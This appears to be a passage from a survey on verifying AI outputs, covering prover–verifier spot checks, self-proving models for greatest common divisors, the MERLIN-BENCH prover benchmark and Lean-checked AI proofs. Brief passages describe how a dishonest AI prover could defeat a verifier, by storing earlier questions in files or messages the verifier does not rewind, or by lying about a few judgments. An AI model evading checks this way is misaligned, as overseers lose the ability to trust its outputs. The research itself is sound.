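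In a test inspired by the pixel debate, a digit classifier supplied the judgments. The tasks used between 256 and about 67 million judgments. The verifier typically asked for about 76, and its chance of accepting a false output was less than one in a trillion. Checking the largest task took an eighth as long as running it directly, but checking saved time only on tasks with more than about seven million judgments. If the spot checks account for the whole guarantee, the tasks must also have been extremely robust, because 76 checks would be enough only if a false output required about 30% of the judgments to be wrong.

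The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that can write files or send messages could record the earlier questions there, so the verifier would have to control everything the model can write to.

Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptography as an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of the assumptions behind it. They cite recent arguments, found by AI, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. One of the weaker hardness results for deceptive features also relies on that hypothesis.

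It is unclear how many useful tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that human judgment is error-prone, so an output that depends on a single judgment isn't worth much anyway. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority view. But their opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose one of its 100 passages is bad, and five people judge each passage by majority vote. The prover can hide the bad passage by lying about three of the 500 judgments. Finding one of those three with 95% probability takes about 500 random checks, so the verifier saves no work. The method is better suited to questions such as whether most passages are acceptable, as long as the acceptable share isn't close to half.

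### Models that prove their answers

Some tasks need no human judgment because a program can check the answer completely. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a small neural network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and prove that it was right. The proof consists of two whole numbers, called Bézout coefficients. For 84 and 30, the greatest common divisor is 6, and −1 and 3 are suitable coefficients because

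(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6.

The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. A prover that claimed 3 would fail because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6, and one that claimed 12 would fail because 12 doesn't divide 30.

This soundness follows from arithmetic and the verifier's program, so it holds against every prover, regardless of how the prover was trained, how much computing power it has or whether it has read the verifier's code. Valid coefficients guarantee the answer for any pair of inputs, so there is no need to estimate precision, κ or α. In the classification game, by contrast, measured soundness depends on the adversary.

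Training affects only completeness, the share of answers that the network can prove.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

In the second row, the network gave the right answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of inputs. In the third, it also learned to write out steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the coefficients, before giving its proof. The network learned to do more than copy the steps it had seen. At every limit on the number of steps shown in training, it proved its answers for more pairs than Euclid's algorithm solves within that limit.

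Amit and colleagues contrast this with a model that is right 90% of the time, whose users can't tell whether a particular answer is among the wrong 10%. With a self-proving model, the user can run the verifier to find out whether the answer is guaranteed. Greatest common divisors only illustrate the idea, since a computer can find the answer with Euclid's algorithm about as easily as it can check the proof. The approach becomes useful when finding a proof is much harder than checking it.

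Training on proofs requires a supply of them. The paper also describes a method that doesn't need existing proofs, in which the model attempts its own and learns from the ones the verifier accepts. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

### Current models as provers

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can satisfy fixed verifiers on harder problems. Its benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH, has 100 cases from 15 problem families. In 36 cases, the model submits a single certificate. Another 40 require an exchange with the verifier, often over many rounds. The last 24 use established checking programs, such as Lean for mathematics and Dafny for software.

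One of the interactive problems is to prove that two networks differ in more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its names and asks the prover which one it picked. A capable prover can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same apart from the names, the shuffled copy contains no clue and even an all-powerful prover has to guess. With 24 independent challenges, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 17 million. For all the interactive problems, the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2⁻²³.

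Models could write code and had ten minutes per case. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 62 of the 100 cases, which was also its average over three runs. Claude 5 Opus passed 59. When Sol had no tools except the connection to the verifier, its score on 18 certificate cases fell from 12 to 2.

Many failures were more procedural than mathematical. Errors in following the protocol or managing tools and time occurred in 44% of the interactive cases that Sol failed and 58% of those that the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra failed. Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's score on these cases from 9 to 14 out of 40. A strategy for the specific problem raised it to 22, while general hints about the method left it at 9.

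The benchmark measures only completeness. All the claims are true, and soundness is proved rather than tested with an adversary. The researchers kept a case only if Sol could solve it within the time limit when given the reference solution and at least one less capable model failed without that solution. Because of this selection, a score of 62 doesn't mean that models can prove 62% of what they know. A failure is still easy to interpret, because a correct strategy would almost never fail by chance.

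### Proofs with and without a checker

The same approach now applies to new mathematics. Shu and colleagues cite, among other examples, an AI-found proof that OpenAI released in September 2026. It shows that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. OpenAI also published a version for Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so a reader doesn't have to trust the model or follow every step of the argument. Without a Lean version, someone has to look for mistakes in ordinary mathematical prose. Human experts did this for another AI result, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

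A proof is like the schedule with 100 requirements, because one bad step, even a single wrong sign, can invalidate the whole thing. Spot checks would be a poor way to find such an error. A proof checker instead checks every step, which takes little computation.

The checker can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, so a correct proof of a slightly different statement will pass. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the theorem, including all the definitions involved, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof. Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that checking that a quotation matches its source doesn't show that the source is right.

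They also list tasks that their guarantees don't cover. Questions of preference, creative work and contested judgments have no agreed truth to check against. Other questions have a true answer, but the evidence is unavailable. The list also includes claims about what a program does on every possible input. Tools such as Dafny can prove some of these, but only against a precise specification, and no method works for all programs.

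Most of the classification tasks in this field have no fixed program that can check the answers. People can agree that a photograph shows a boat or that a review is hostile, but nobody has written a definition that a program could use to check these labels. Researchers therefore train verifiers for these tasks.
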